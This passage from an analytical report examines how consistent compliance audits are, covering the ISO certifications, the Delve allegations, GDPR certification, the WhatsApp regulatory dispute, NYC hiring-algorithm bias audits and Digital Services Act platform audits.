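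Statistical comparisons have found similar results. In one, facilities with and without ISO 14001 certificates did not differ significantly overall in environmental performance. Certified facilities did better than uncertified ones only if they had implemented the standard well. All certified facilities held the same certificate, so a customer could not have used it to tell which had implemented the standard well.

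Other results are more favourable to certification. Among 583 listed companies in 46 countries between 2009 and 2018, adopting ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, was associated with lower carbon emissions relative to company size and with higher profits. But well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit comes from the standard. Certification probably mainly helps organisations that take it seriously.

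It is less clear how far auditors are to blame for certifying the rest. Some probably missed or tolerated systems that existed only on paper. But ISO 14001 requires a system for managing environmental effects and sets no limit on pollution, so a facility with poor results can still meet the standard. Likewise, weak security at a company certified under ISO 27001 does not necessarily mean that the auditor made a mistake.

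### Near-identical reports in 2026

Companies now sell software that collects evidence for security audits and drafts much of the paperwork. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a customer of Delve, one of these companies, accused Delve of faking compliance. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve had said in January that it had more than 1,000 customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that the allegations cover both ISO 27001 and SOC 2, a type of report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls.

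The evidence that is easiest to check is a set of 575 leaked files, which *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) searched for repeated text. Of these, 494 were SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts, and 493 of them contained the same sentence about security software. In 259 reports, the auditor was supposed to have tested controls over a period of about three months. All 259 gave the same test conclusions, one of which was missing the same word in every report. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its own systems.

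Standard wording is normal in audit reports, but some of these conclusions were statements of fact about each client. All 259 reports said, for example, that there had been no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities during the period. If each client independently had a 90% chance of making no such change, the chance that none of them did would be:

0.90^259 ≈ 1 in 700 billion

Even if the chance for each client were 99%, the chance for all of them together would be only about 7%. So if the files are genuine, at least some of the conclusions were probably false.

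Delve's chief executive told customers that the allegations were false and their audit reports valid. The company said it expected some overlap because templates were only a starting point. That would explain similar drafts, but deepdelver also compared drafts with published final reports and found that, in the examples shown, only the auditor's signature had been added. Deepdelver is anonymous and plainly hostile to the company, so the repeated text deserves more weight than the claims about intent.

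The text analysis concerns SOC 2. The 81 ISO 27001 files in the leak were forms, not audit reports, so they can't show whether ISO 27001 auditors also signed identical work. More relevant to ISO 27001 is the allegation that Delve's software offered every customer the same ten risks, which they could accept as their own risk assessment. Organisations choose their ISO 27001 controls based on that assessment, so if they accepted the stock list, the auditor would be checking controls against risks that nobody had considered.

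If the allegations are true, this is an extreme case of checklist drift by both the auditor and the auditee. Some of the alleged conduct, such as supplying minutes of board meetings that never took place, would be fabrication. A witness accompanying the auditor would have had a good chance of noticing that nobody examined the evidence.

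## Data protection assurance under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it does not require a yearly external audit. Organisations must be able to show that they comply, but they largely check this themselves. Many must appoint a data protection officer, and all must carry out an impact assessment before they use personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. National data protection authorities can audit organisations and fine them. An organisation can also pay an accredited body to certify some of its activities.

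Certification is the only one of these checks that provides assurance from an independent auditor. The data protection officer works for the organisation, the organisation writes its own impact assessments, and an authority's audit is a regulatory inspection. Certification began more than four years after the law began to apply, and nobody appears to have published a duplicate audit or a seeded-fault test of the certifiers. There is better evidence on how consistent judgements are under the GDPR, because several authorities have judged the same company on the same facts, and researchers have measured how often trained readers agree about the same privacy policy.

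### Checks by the organisation itself

In preliminary discussions for *We Are Not There Yet* (2023), a study of how organisations manage knowledge about privacy, data protection officers and other specialists said they often acted as auditors and critics of their own organisations. The study also found that they lacked a clear job description, so an officer may have little guidance on what a competent check involves.

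An impact assessment is more structured. If Harbour Cold Store wanted cameras that track its staff in the cold rooms, it would have to describe what the cameras record and why, consider whether it needs them, assess the risks to staff (a manager might use the footage to time their breaks) and decide how to reduce those risks.

The GDPR does not prescribe a method for assessing data protection risk, and many organisations use templates. Regulators, insurers and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) offer them. Most participants in the study *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023) used an NHS matrix to measure risk and found it very useful.

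Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025. Few followed an established assessment method, and most organisations adapted the process to their own routines. Interviewees thought assessments neglected the interests of the people whose data was involved. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit test of whether an assessment was good. One pointed out that a template ensures people fill in the fields, but not that their answers are right.

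This is checklist drift in which the auditee fills in the checklist. Wairimu and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how common it is. But almost seven years after impact assessments became compulsory, these professionals had not developed a shared idea of a good one through practice alone. Some of them expected to use their existing data protection assessments as the basis for the fundamental rights assessments that the EU AI Act requires for certain systems, which could then have the same weakness.

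### Four years to the first certifier

Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR set out how certification works. A scheme owner writes criteria that turn the law into requirements an auditor can test. A national authority approves the criteria for a national scheme, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities, approves those for an EU-wide seal. Certification bodies need accreditation before they can issue certificates. A certificate does not protect its holder from investigation or fines.

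A study for the European Commission, published in 2019, identified 117 existing privacy schemes. But at the start none had criteria approved under the GDPR, and the authorities were still working out how to judge such criteria.

Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, moved first and wrote a scheme of its own, GDPR-CARPA. The dates below come mainly from CNPD's *The certification scheme "GDPR CARPA"* and its announcement *Certification in the field of data protection* (2022):

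| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | The CNPD opens its first public consultation on GDPR-CARPA |
| End of 2020 | It sends the EDPB its requirements for accrediting certifiers |
| May 2021 | It opens a second consultation on the scheme |
| End of 2021 | It sends the certification criteria to the EDPB |
| February 2022 | The EDPB publishes its opinion, the first on any national scheme |
| May 2022 | The CNPD adopts GDPR-CARPA |
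| October 2022 | The CNPD accredits EY PFS Solutions, the first GDPR certifier in Europe |

The EDPB's formal review took at most a few months, but the criteria took about three and a half years to reach it. During those years, the CNPD revised its draft after comments from Luxembourg and other countries, and helped the EDPB create the procedure for approving schemes. The EDPB's guidance on assessing certification criteria was out for consultation until May 2021, according to the EDPB's *Opinion 14/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026). After the review, accrediting the first certifier took another five months.

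Much of the difficulty lies in the law's wording. The GDPR requires organisations to take "appropriate" measures and lets them use data for "legitimate interests", but an auditor needs to know what counts as a failure. Guidance from the authorities left some concrete questions open. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025), a study of the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking, found no unified and specific guidance from EU authorities on many common designs.

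### What the certifiers check

A GDPR-CARPA audit follows ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard. As in a Sarbanes-Oxley audit, the auditor checks both the design of a procedure and whether staff follow it. At Harbour, for example, the auditor might read the procedure for answering former employees who ask for a copy of their data, then check how staff handled a sample of past requests. The auditor's report covers a period rather than a single day. The certificate lasts three years, but the organisation must pass a full audit every year, which is stricter than the shorter surveillance visits under ISO 27001.

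The scheme also covers only organisations established in Luxembourg, and only the data processing they submit. It excludes processing aimed at children under 16, processing under the joint control of several organisations, and data on criminal convictions. It certifies that the organisation has a system for managing security, not that data is secure, so a customer who wants assurance about security needs a different certificate.

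In October 2022, Europrivacy became the first scheme approved for the whole EU. Approval did not make seals immediately available to everyone. Europrivacy's *A new wave is coming* said that several certification bodies were still completing their accreditation. In 2024, PwC Luxembourg's *A Europe First* announced that the firm had obtained what it described as the first European Data Protection Seal. If it was the first, it came about six years after the GDPR began to apply.

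The criteria have continued to change. In April 2026 the EDPB approved a revised version that extends Europrivacy to organisations outside the European Economic Area that are subject to the GDPR. It also clarifies or tightens the criteria in several areas, including subcontractors, data breaches and risk assessment. Certifiers may use the old version until the end of 2026, and certificates issued under it will last their full three years. A customer who sees the seal in 2028 will therefore have to ask which version the auditor used.

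The EDPB approves a scheme's criteria but not the methods for testing whether they are met. Two certifiers could therefore apply the same approved criterion and gather very different evidence. South African certification bodies differed in a similar way when they applied the guidelines for ISO 9001 audits. It is unknown whether this has happened under the GDPR.

### How authorities disagreed about WhatsApp

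National authorities are regulators, not auditors, but like auditors, they must apply broadly worded terms to particular companies. When a company operates across the EU, one lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If it can't resolve their objections, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) decides.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in December 2018 into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. The inquiry also covered people who had never used WhatsApp, because the app could collect their phone numbers from a user's address book.

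An Irish investigator reported in September 2019, and a separate decision-maker prepared the draft decision, which went to the other authorities in December 2020. Eight authorities from seven countries objected. (Germany has both federal and regional authorities.) EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021) sets out who thought what. Four of the disputed questions were:

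| Question | Irish investigator | Irish draft | Objecting authorities | EDPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did WhatsApp explain its "legitimate interests" clearly enough? | No | Yes | No (Germany, Italy, Poland) | No |
| Were non-users' phone numbers still personal data after WhatsApp had converted them into codes? | Yes | No | Yes (France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Netherlands, Portugal) | Yes |
| Should the fine reflect every infringement? | – | No, only the gravest | Yes (France, Germany, Portugal) | Yes |
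| Did WhatsApp break the law intentionally? | – | No | Yes (Hungary, Italy) | No |

The investigator and the decision-maker at the same authority disagreed about whether WhatsApp's privacy notice explained its legitimate interests. The notice listed interests such as providing "measurement, analytics, and other business services". The decision-maker thought users could tell from the list which interests WhatsApp was pursuing. The investigator thought the notice confused WhatsApp's interests with its purposes and did not link them to specific uses of data. The EDPB agreed with the investigator and added that readers couldn't tell what the "other business services" were.

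WhatsApp converted each non-user's phone number into a shortened code, and said that every code matched at least 16 possible numbers, so nobody could tell which one it came from. The objectors answered that 16 was the maximum. If a code matches 16 numbers, but phone companies have never issued five of them and ten belong to WhatsApp users, WhatsApp can rule out those 15, and the code identifies a single person. The Dutch authority calculated that a computer with 2017 hardware could build a table of codes for all 54 million Dutch mobile numbers in about three minutes.

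Ireland reasonably replied that several of the scenarios assumed WhatsApp already had the phone number it was trying to recover, and that if any risk of identification were too much, almost no data would count as anonymous. But the EDPB concluded that the risk here was well above zero, partly because WhatsApp stored each code beside the numbers of the users who had that contact.

Ireland reduced its proposed fine from €75–100 million to €30–50 million because the decision-maker concluded that the codes were not personal data.

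The authorities also read the rule on multiple infringements differently. Under the GDPR, a fine for linked infringements "shall not exceed the amount specified for the gravest infringement". Suppose an authority would fine a company €50 million for one infringement and €30 million for another linked to it. On Ireland's reading, the total could not exceed €50 million. The EDPB read the "amount specified" as the legal maximum, which depends on the company's turnover, so the authority could impose more than €50 million, up to that maximum. The EDPB also told Ireland to consider turnover when setting the fine, as well as when calculating the maximum.

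In August 2021 Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2022). The fine was four and a half times the top of the range Ireland had proposed. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021) reported that WhatsApp also got three months to comply instead of six.

We can't use this case to estimate how often authorities disagree, since it reached the EDPB only because they did. The objecting authorities worked from Ireland's draft and did not investigate WhatsApp again, so the case was not a duplicate audit either. Some of them may have wanted tougher enforcement. But all were specialists whom WhatsApp had neither chosen nor paid, so an auditor's fear of losing a client can't explain their disagreement over the privacy notice and the codes. Haste probably explains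 little of it either, since Ireland had worked on the case for two years before it sent out its draft, and the other authorities had almost four months to study it before they gave their final views. An auditor who had to certify the same notice within a few weeks would have to interpret the same open terms.

The EDPB's decision settled the dispute between the authorities, but WhatsApp challenged it. A lower EU court dismissed the case in 2022 without considering the merits. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) overturned that dismissal and sent the case back to the lower court, which will rule on questions including whether WhatsApp broke the law. By then, more than seven years after the inquiry began, the courts had still not decided whether the authorities' interpretation was correct.

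### Attempts to make authorities more consistent

Disagreements continued after the EDPB's decisions. According to IAPP's *EDPB releases WhatsApp decision* (2023), Ireland fined WhatsApp €5.5 million in another case in January 2023 but refused to carry out further orders from the EDPB and proposed to take the board to court. In its 2024 GDPR review, the European Commission noted that authorities still interpreted some key concepts differently.

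The Commission proposed new procedural rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them in late 2025. They will apply from April 2027. The rules set deadlines for investigations and require a lead authority to send the others a summary of the key issues early on, so that they can comment before it drafts a decision. Germany had asked for something similar in the WhatsApp case, where it objected that Ireland should have agreed the scope of the inquiry with the other authorities before starting.

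Earlier discussion should prevent some disputes about scope. It will do less to prevent disputes over what the law means, such as whether a code that might match one person or sixteen is personal data. Authorities can learn the answer only from guidance and court rulings, and the WhatsApp case shows that court rulings can be slow to arrive.

### How often trained readers agree

Researchers who build software to check privacy policies first need people to label examples, and they often publish how much the labellers agreed. These studies come closer to duplicate audits because several people judge the same text independently. But most labellers were students or trained annotators rather than practising lawyers or certifiers.

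In OPP-115, an early study, three law students labelled passages of privacy policies using the same written instructions. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) reports that their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, averaged 0.71 but ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 depending on the subject of the passage. The students still disagreed a good deal on the more ambiguous subjects, despite their legal training and shared instructions.

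Agreement also depends on how detailed the question is. For *AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies* (2021), a second person checked the labels marking GDPR-required information in 24 policies. Kappa was 0.71 for individual sentences but 0.87 for whole policies. This makes sense because two readers may choose different sentences as the one that states the company's legal basis and still agree that the policy states one. Most disagreements concerned the purposes and legal basis of data use, on which the Irish investigator and decision-maker had also disagreed.

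The highest agreement scores come from questions chosen to be easy to answer. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025) examined the effect of a new Swiss privacy law and kept to obligations that readers could assess objectively. On 20 policies, agreement ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and was highest for whether a policy mentions the right to complain to an authority. The researchers accept that their method can't measure the quality of what a policy discloses. Quality was the point of dispute in the WhatsApp case, where the authorities agreed that the notice mentioned legitimate interests but disagreed about whether it explained them well enough.

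Researchers can also exclude hard cases. In *Automated Detection of GDPR Disclosure Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2021), legal experts trained six people to sort passages from 1,080 policies into 18 categories of required information, with four people reading each policy. For 13.4% of passages, only half of the readers agreed on a label, and they had to discuss those passages. The researchers discarded passages with less agreement than that. An auditor can't discard an ambiguous passage, so agreement in real audits would probably be lower than in the finished dataset.

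Software can produce much more agreement without showing that the agreed answers are correct. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* used three language models to classify privacy policies, and they agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.86. When the researchers tested the method on the OPP-115 passages, its agreement with the law students' majority view was only 0.63. The two figures come from different sets of policies, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the researchers warn that the models probably learned from much of the same text and may share weaknesses in reading legal language.

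## The first legally required audits of algorithms, in New York City and the EU

Two laws require outside audits of algorithms, while certification of AI management and audits of leading AI developers remain largely voluntary. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, including the systems that recommend posts and videos. The first DSA audit reports came out in late 2024.

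New York's law leaves much less to the auditor's judgement than the DSA does. New York's auditors must perform a calculation that can be done in a spreadsheet, whereas DSA auditors must decide, among other things, whether a company has taken reasonable and effective measures against risks to society.

### The impact ratio

Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

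The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most favoured group

Suppose Harbour Cold Store uses software to pick applicants for interview, and it picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so Harbour could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, though doing so might break other laws against discrimination.

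Auditors with the same figures will get the same ratio, but they may choose different figures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it. If Harbour's managers hire 50% of the men they interview and 40% of the women, the ratio for the whole process is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. One auditor could therefore report 0.8 for the tool alone, and another 0.64 for the whole process.

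The ratio is unstable when groups are small. If only ten women had applied and the software had picked four, picking one more would have raised the ratio from 0.8 to 1.0, and picking one fewer would have lowered it to 0.6.

Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the city first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, then changed to comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither method reliably detects bias. For example, the median method gives a ratio of 1 if 50 of Harbour's 100 male applicants and 50 of its 100 female applicants score above the median. But if those 50 men all score 90 and those 50 women all score 60, and Harbour interviews the 40 highest scorers, it will interview only men.

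The ratio also doesn't show why the groups differ or whether the tool picks good workers. A tool that rejects most older or disabled applicants could still get a perfect result, because the law requires comparisons only by sex and by race or ethnicity. Some auditors examine more than the law requires. The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draw on practitioners' experience, also cover how the company manages the tool and assesses its risks. One "bias audit" may therefore involve much more work than another.

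### Why so few employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and may conclude that it doesn't because its recruiters use their own judgment. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that uses no such software from one that considers its software exempt or one that ignores the law.

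Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair by this measure, but employers with bad results could also have avoided publishing them by dropping the tool or deciding that the law didn't apply. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. The interviewees said the definitions of a covered tool and an independent auditor were unclear, and they disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the companies that build the tools. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) reports similar problems from Eticas, an audit firm that studied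 published audits while developing compliance software. These include data reliability and which demographic groups the audits cover.

Groves and colleagues counted only 19 published audits in the first six months, so auditors got little practice. More practice would do little to help them with missing data, and it wouldn't help an employer work out whether the law applied.

### The city and the state check the same 32 companies

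The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an assessment of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that state auditors examined the same 32 companies the department had reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post.

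If the 17 cases were at 17 different companies and included the one the department had found, the two bodies agreed on that company and on the 15 that both cleared. That is 16 out of 32, or 50%. Chance alone would give about 47%, because the department cleared nearly everyone:

kappa = (0.50 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) = 0.06

Agreement was better if some companies accounted for several cases each.

Differences between companies can't explain this gap, so it is unusually direct evidence of inconsistency. It is still weaker evidence than a proper duplicate audit would give, because the state auditors were assessing the department and so had a reason to look hard for what it had missed, and their 17 cases were only potential violations. Both bodies were checking whether employers had followed the law, so neither result shows whether the bias audits were accurate.

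The department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed no AI use and posted no audit. Complaints from applicants might have helped it identify such employers, but it received only two in two years, and applicants often don't know that software has screened them. The state auditors, who made 12 test calls, also criticised how the city handled complaints. They called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department agreed to adopt most of their recommendations.

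### What an audit under the Digital Services Act involves

The DSA's audit rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. Article 37 requires each service to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must assess whether the service complies with the Act's obligations with "a reasonable level of assurance", as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains. This is the higher of the two levels in international assurance standards.

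Under Article 37, as reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor can give a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion. If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then publishes a report on what it will do about these recommendations.

Auditors need proven expertise in risk management and the technical ability to audit algorithms. They must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. They may not accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must give them all relevant data. Another EU regulation sets out how to perform the audits and requires relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence, but neither law specifies how much evidence is sufficient.

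Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, performed 17 of the first 19 audits. Almost all the services received a negative overall opinion, but a service could fail overall by breaking a single obligation. Auditors gave positive opinions on 72% of individual obligations, positive opinions with comments on 17% and negative opinions on 11%, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

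### How auditors tested the same obligation

Article 27(3) of the Act requires platforms with several options for recommending content to let users easily choose and change their preferred option. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) and *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) both compared how auditors checked this in the first round of audits.

| Service | Auditor | What the auditor reported doing |
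|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Checked that users could find and change the options |
| Pinterest | EY | Read documents and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snapchat | EY | Checked whether the company had tested and approved a sample of its systems under its own policies |
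| TikTok | KPMG | Could not get enough evidence that the options had worked throughout the period |
| X | FTI Consulting | Did not carry out planned tests, for lack of audit resources |

If a Facebook user could find and change the setting but still saw the same posts, the test EY described for Facebook would not necessarily reveal the problem. EY's test for YouTube probably would reveal a problem of this kind, so the inconsistency existed within a single firm as well as between firms with different manuals.

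KPMG asked a harder question, whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the roughly ten-month audit period, and admitted that it couldn't answer. According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor acknowledged such limits, while other platforms passed even though their auditors faced similar difficulties. TikTok's audit opinion may therefore look worse than Facebook's because the auditors differed in what they were willing to sign, not because TikTok's controls were worse.

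The benchmarks varied too. The Act requires the options to be "directly and easily accessible". Pinterest took this to include a pop-up and access within one click, whereas Snapchat referred to tools available to all users. The companies wrote these definitions, and auditors generally used them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY's contract with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation.

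Relying on a company's definition can make an obligation much easier to meet. Platforms may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. For Meta, EY treated the age users had entered as conclusive, so it didn't have to examine whether Meta could recognise a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20. For YouTube, EY reported that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how the service separated minors from adults, but published no error rate or method.

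Solarova and colleagues read the public versions of only four reports, without the confidential annexes, so the auditors may have tested more than those versions describe. But EY stated in its report on YouTube that it gave no assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. Holznagel reasonably calls this a white flag, since the Act requires auditors to be able to audit algorithms.

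### Conclusions that auditors withheld

EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. The auditors argued that the European Commission, which was investigating the companies, might hold important evidence they hadn't seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes the large accounting firms, had recommended this approach.

The argument has some force, because an auditor who knows that contrary evidence may exist can't easily offer reasonable assurance, and withholding an opinion is more honest than giving an unsupported one. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel objects that nothing in Article 37 explicitly allows auditors to skip an obligation under investigation, and that EY itself said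 Facebook had cooperated fully.

FTI showed that an auditor could reach a conclusion in these circumstances. The Commission had opened an investigation into X in December 2023, partly over Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as harm to minors or to public debate. FTI still gave X negative opinions under both articles. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected these risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of its data-related risks but did not give it to FTI.

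Withholding an opinion also deprives the auditor of feedback. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of its "For You" feed drawing users into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the view concerned Articles 34 and 35, on which KPMG had withheld its main conclusions in September 2024. The announcement came more than two years later, and KPMG had no first-year judgement to compare with it.

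### The second round, in 2025

Auditors published 23 reports in late 2025. The share of positive opinions on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms itself, describes this as a steady improvement. The results for particular obligations were more mixed:

| Obligation | Negative opinions, 2024 | Negative opinions, 2025 |
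|---|---|---|
| Explain recommender systems and offer options (Articles 27 and 38) | 13 to 25% | 0% |
| Avoid manipulative design (Article 25) | About 26% | 5% |
| Process reports of illegal content properly (Article 16.6) | 36% | 14% |
| Tell people promptly what was decided about their report (Article 16.5) | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from approved organisations (Article 22.1) | 0% | 23% |

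Negative opinions on Article 16.5 rose from roughly three services to nine or ten, whereas they should have fallen for every article if auditors had simply become more lenient. The four services audited for the first time in 2025 can't account for the whole increase, even if all four failed. Either more companies were late with their decisions, or auditors became better at checking.

The disappearance of negative opinions on recommender systems is harder to interpret. KPMG says many of the earlier negative opinions resulted from insufficient controls, and about half the services moved from negative to "positive with comments". Companies may have fixed their controls. But auditors still often found that platforms gave too little detail on how they weigh different factors, and the auditors may have begun to comment on this instead of failing platforms for it.

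Most auditors now included a table of opinions for every obligation, which made the reports easier to compare. They still did not describe their tests consistently.

### Differences between auditors and differences between companies

Nobody has published a duplicate audit under the DSA. The nearest substitute is a comparison of X's first two audits, because X replaced FTI with BDO for the second round. BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, withheld its conclusions on obligations under investigation, including those on which FTI had given negative conclusions.

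X had refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, so improvement at X probably doesn't explain the change. FTI and BDO followed different policies on when to give an opinion. The case shows that a company can replace a critical auditor with one likely to withhold an opinion, much as companies could shop around for a lenient payment card assessor. It doesn't show that two auditors weighed the same evidence differently, because BDO didn't clear X of the failings FTI had found.

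Auditors also disagreed about how investigations should affect the overall opinion. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although every opinion it gave on an individual obligation was positive or positive with comments. EY responded to the same problem at Facebook and Instagram by giving no overall opinion.

Auditors even differed in how they labelled faults that a company had fixed during the audit period. The 2025 report on Google Play lists such faults under a form of "negative" (Google, 2025), but KPMG found that some auditors put them under "positive with comments". If two app stores both failed to label some advertisements until March and then corrected the problem, one could get a negative opinion and the other a positive one. Comparing companies by their share of negative opinions is therefore unreliable.

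Other differences between the audit reports may reflect real differences between the platforms. FTI found many more problems at X than the large accounting firms found elsewhere, but Holznagel accepts that X may have complied less. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical. Solarova and colleagues take this as a sign that the audits were too coarse, but the two services have the same owner and may share many systems and policies.

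The most puzzling case is Wikipedia, which was the only service without a negative opinion in 2024 but had the highest share of negative opinions in 2025. It kept the same auditor, so a difference between firms can't explain the change. Wikipedia may have complied less, or its auditor may have learned what to look for. KPMG's method also exaggerates the change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law and KPMG counted it for every obligation within that article.

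### How much of the problem lay in the law

The first reports exposed gaps in the law as well as in the auditors' skill. EY noted in its Facebook audit that many obligations contained ambiguous terms that the company had to define itself. Chapman thinks such variation is foreseeable given the Commission's limited guidance, and that some experimentation in the early years is useful. The reports also made companies' private benchmarks public. For instance, Facebook interprets "without undue delay" as 72 hours when it decides on users' complaints, and it starts restricting people who "frequently" post illegal content at seven violations in a year.

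The audit rules are also ambiguous. They require auditors to analyse whether a company has identified its systemic risks diligently, but most of the detailed provisions concern how the company carried out its assessment. Auditors could conclude that checking the procedure was enough, and most did. They often recommended clearer policies and better documents, but rarely questioned whether the company had found the right risks.

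Holznagel answers that auditors must assess compliance with the law, so they have to decide what it means even if they sometimes disagree. FTI did this in places, for example by applying readability tests to X's terms and conditions. The law's vague wording explains why auditors used different benchmarks, but not why EY tested the effect of users' choices on YouTube and described no such test for Facebook, or why auditors published so little about their methods.

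The third round may help separate these causes. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users their age is not enough. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies now compare their procedures with these guidelines. If vague law caused most of the inconsistency, auditors' judgements on protecting minors should converge more than their judgements on obligations without new guidance.

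Some of the third-round reports had still not appeared by 1 December 2026, so it is too early to check this. In one early result, the auditor FTI found its client, Pornhub, non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, but FTI rejected that argument.

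In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), which extends the audits to a new kind of service. ChatGPT's auditor will have to assess systemic risks from a chatbot that composes its own answers, even though auditors still disagree about how to test a recommender system.

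## Auditing AI management systems and frontier AI developers

The audits in New York and under the Digital Services Act each cover a particular use of algorithms. Newer arrangements cover the organisations that build or use AI, including frontier developers (the companies with the most capable models). Most of these arrangements are voluntary or have not started, so there is almost no evidence yet of how good the auditors are.

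| Arrangement | Who audits | Against what | Who checks the auditor | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification bodies | An international standard for managing AI | National accreditation bodies | Voluntary, in use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider itself or an independent "notified body" | The Act, with technical standards still in preparation | National authorities | Starts in December 2027 and August 2028 |
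| UK roadmap | Private assurance firms | Whatever the firm and its client agree | No dedicated body | Voluntary, in development |
| Illinois law on frontier developers | A third party that the developer hires | The law and the developer's own safety framework | No dedicated body | Audits start in January 2028 |

### Certificates for AI management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation that provides, develops or uses AI should manage it. It works much like ISO 27001, including in letting the organisation choose its own scope.

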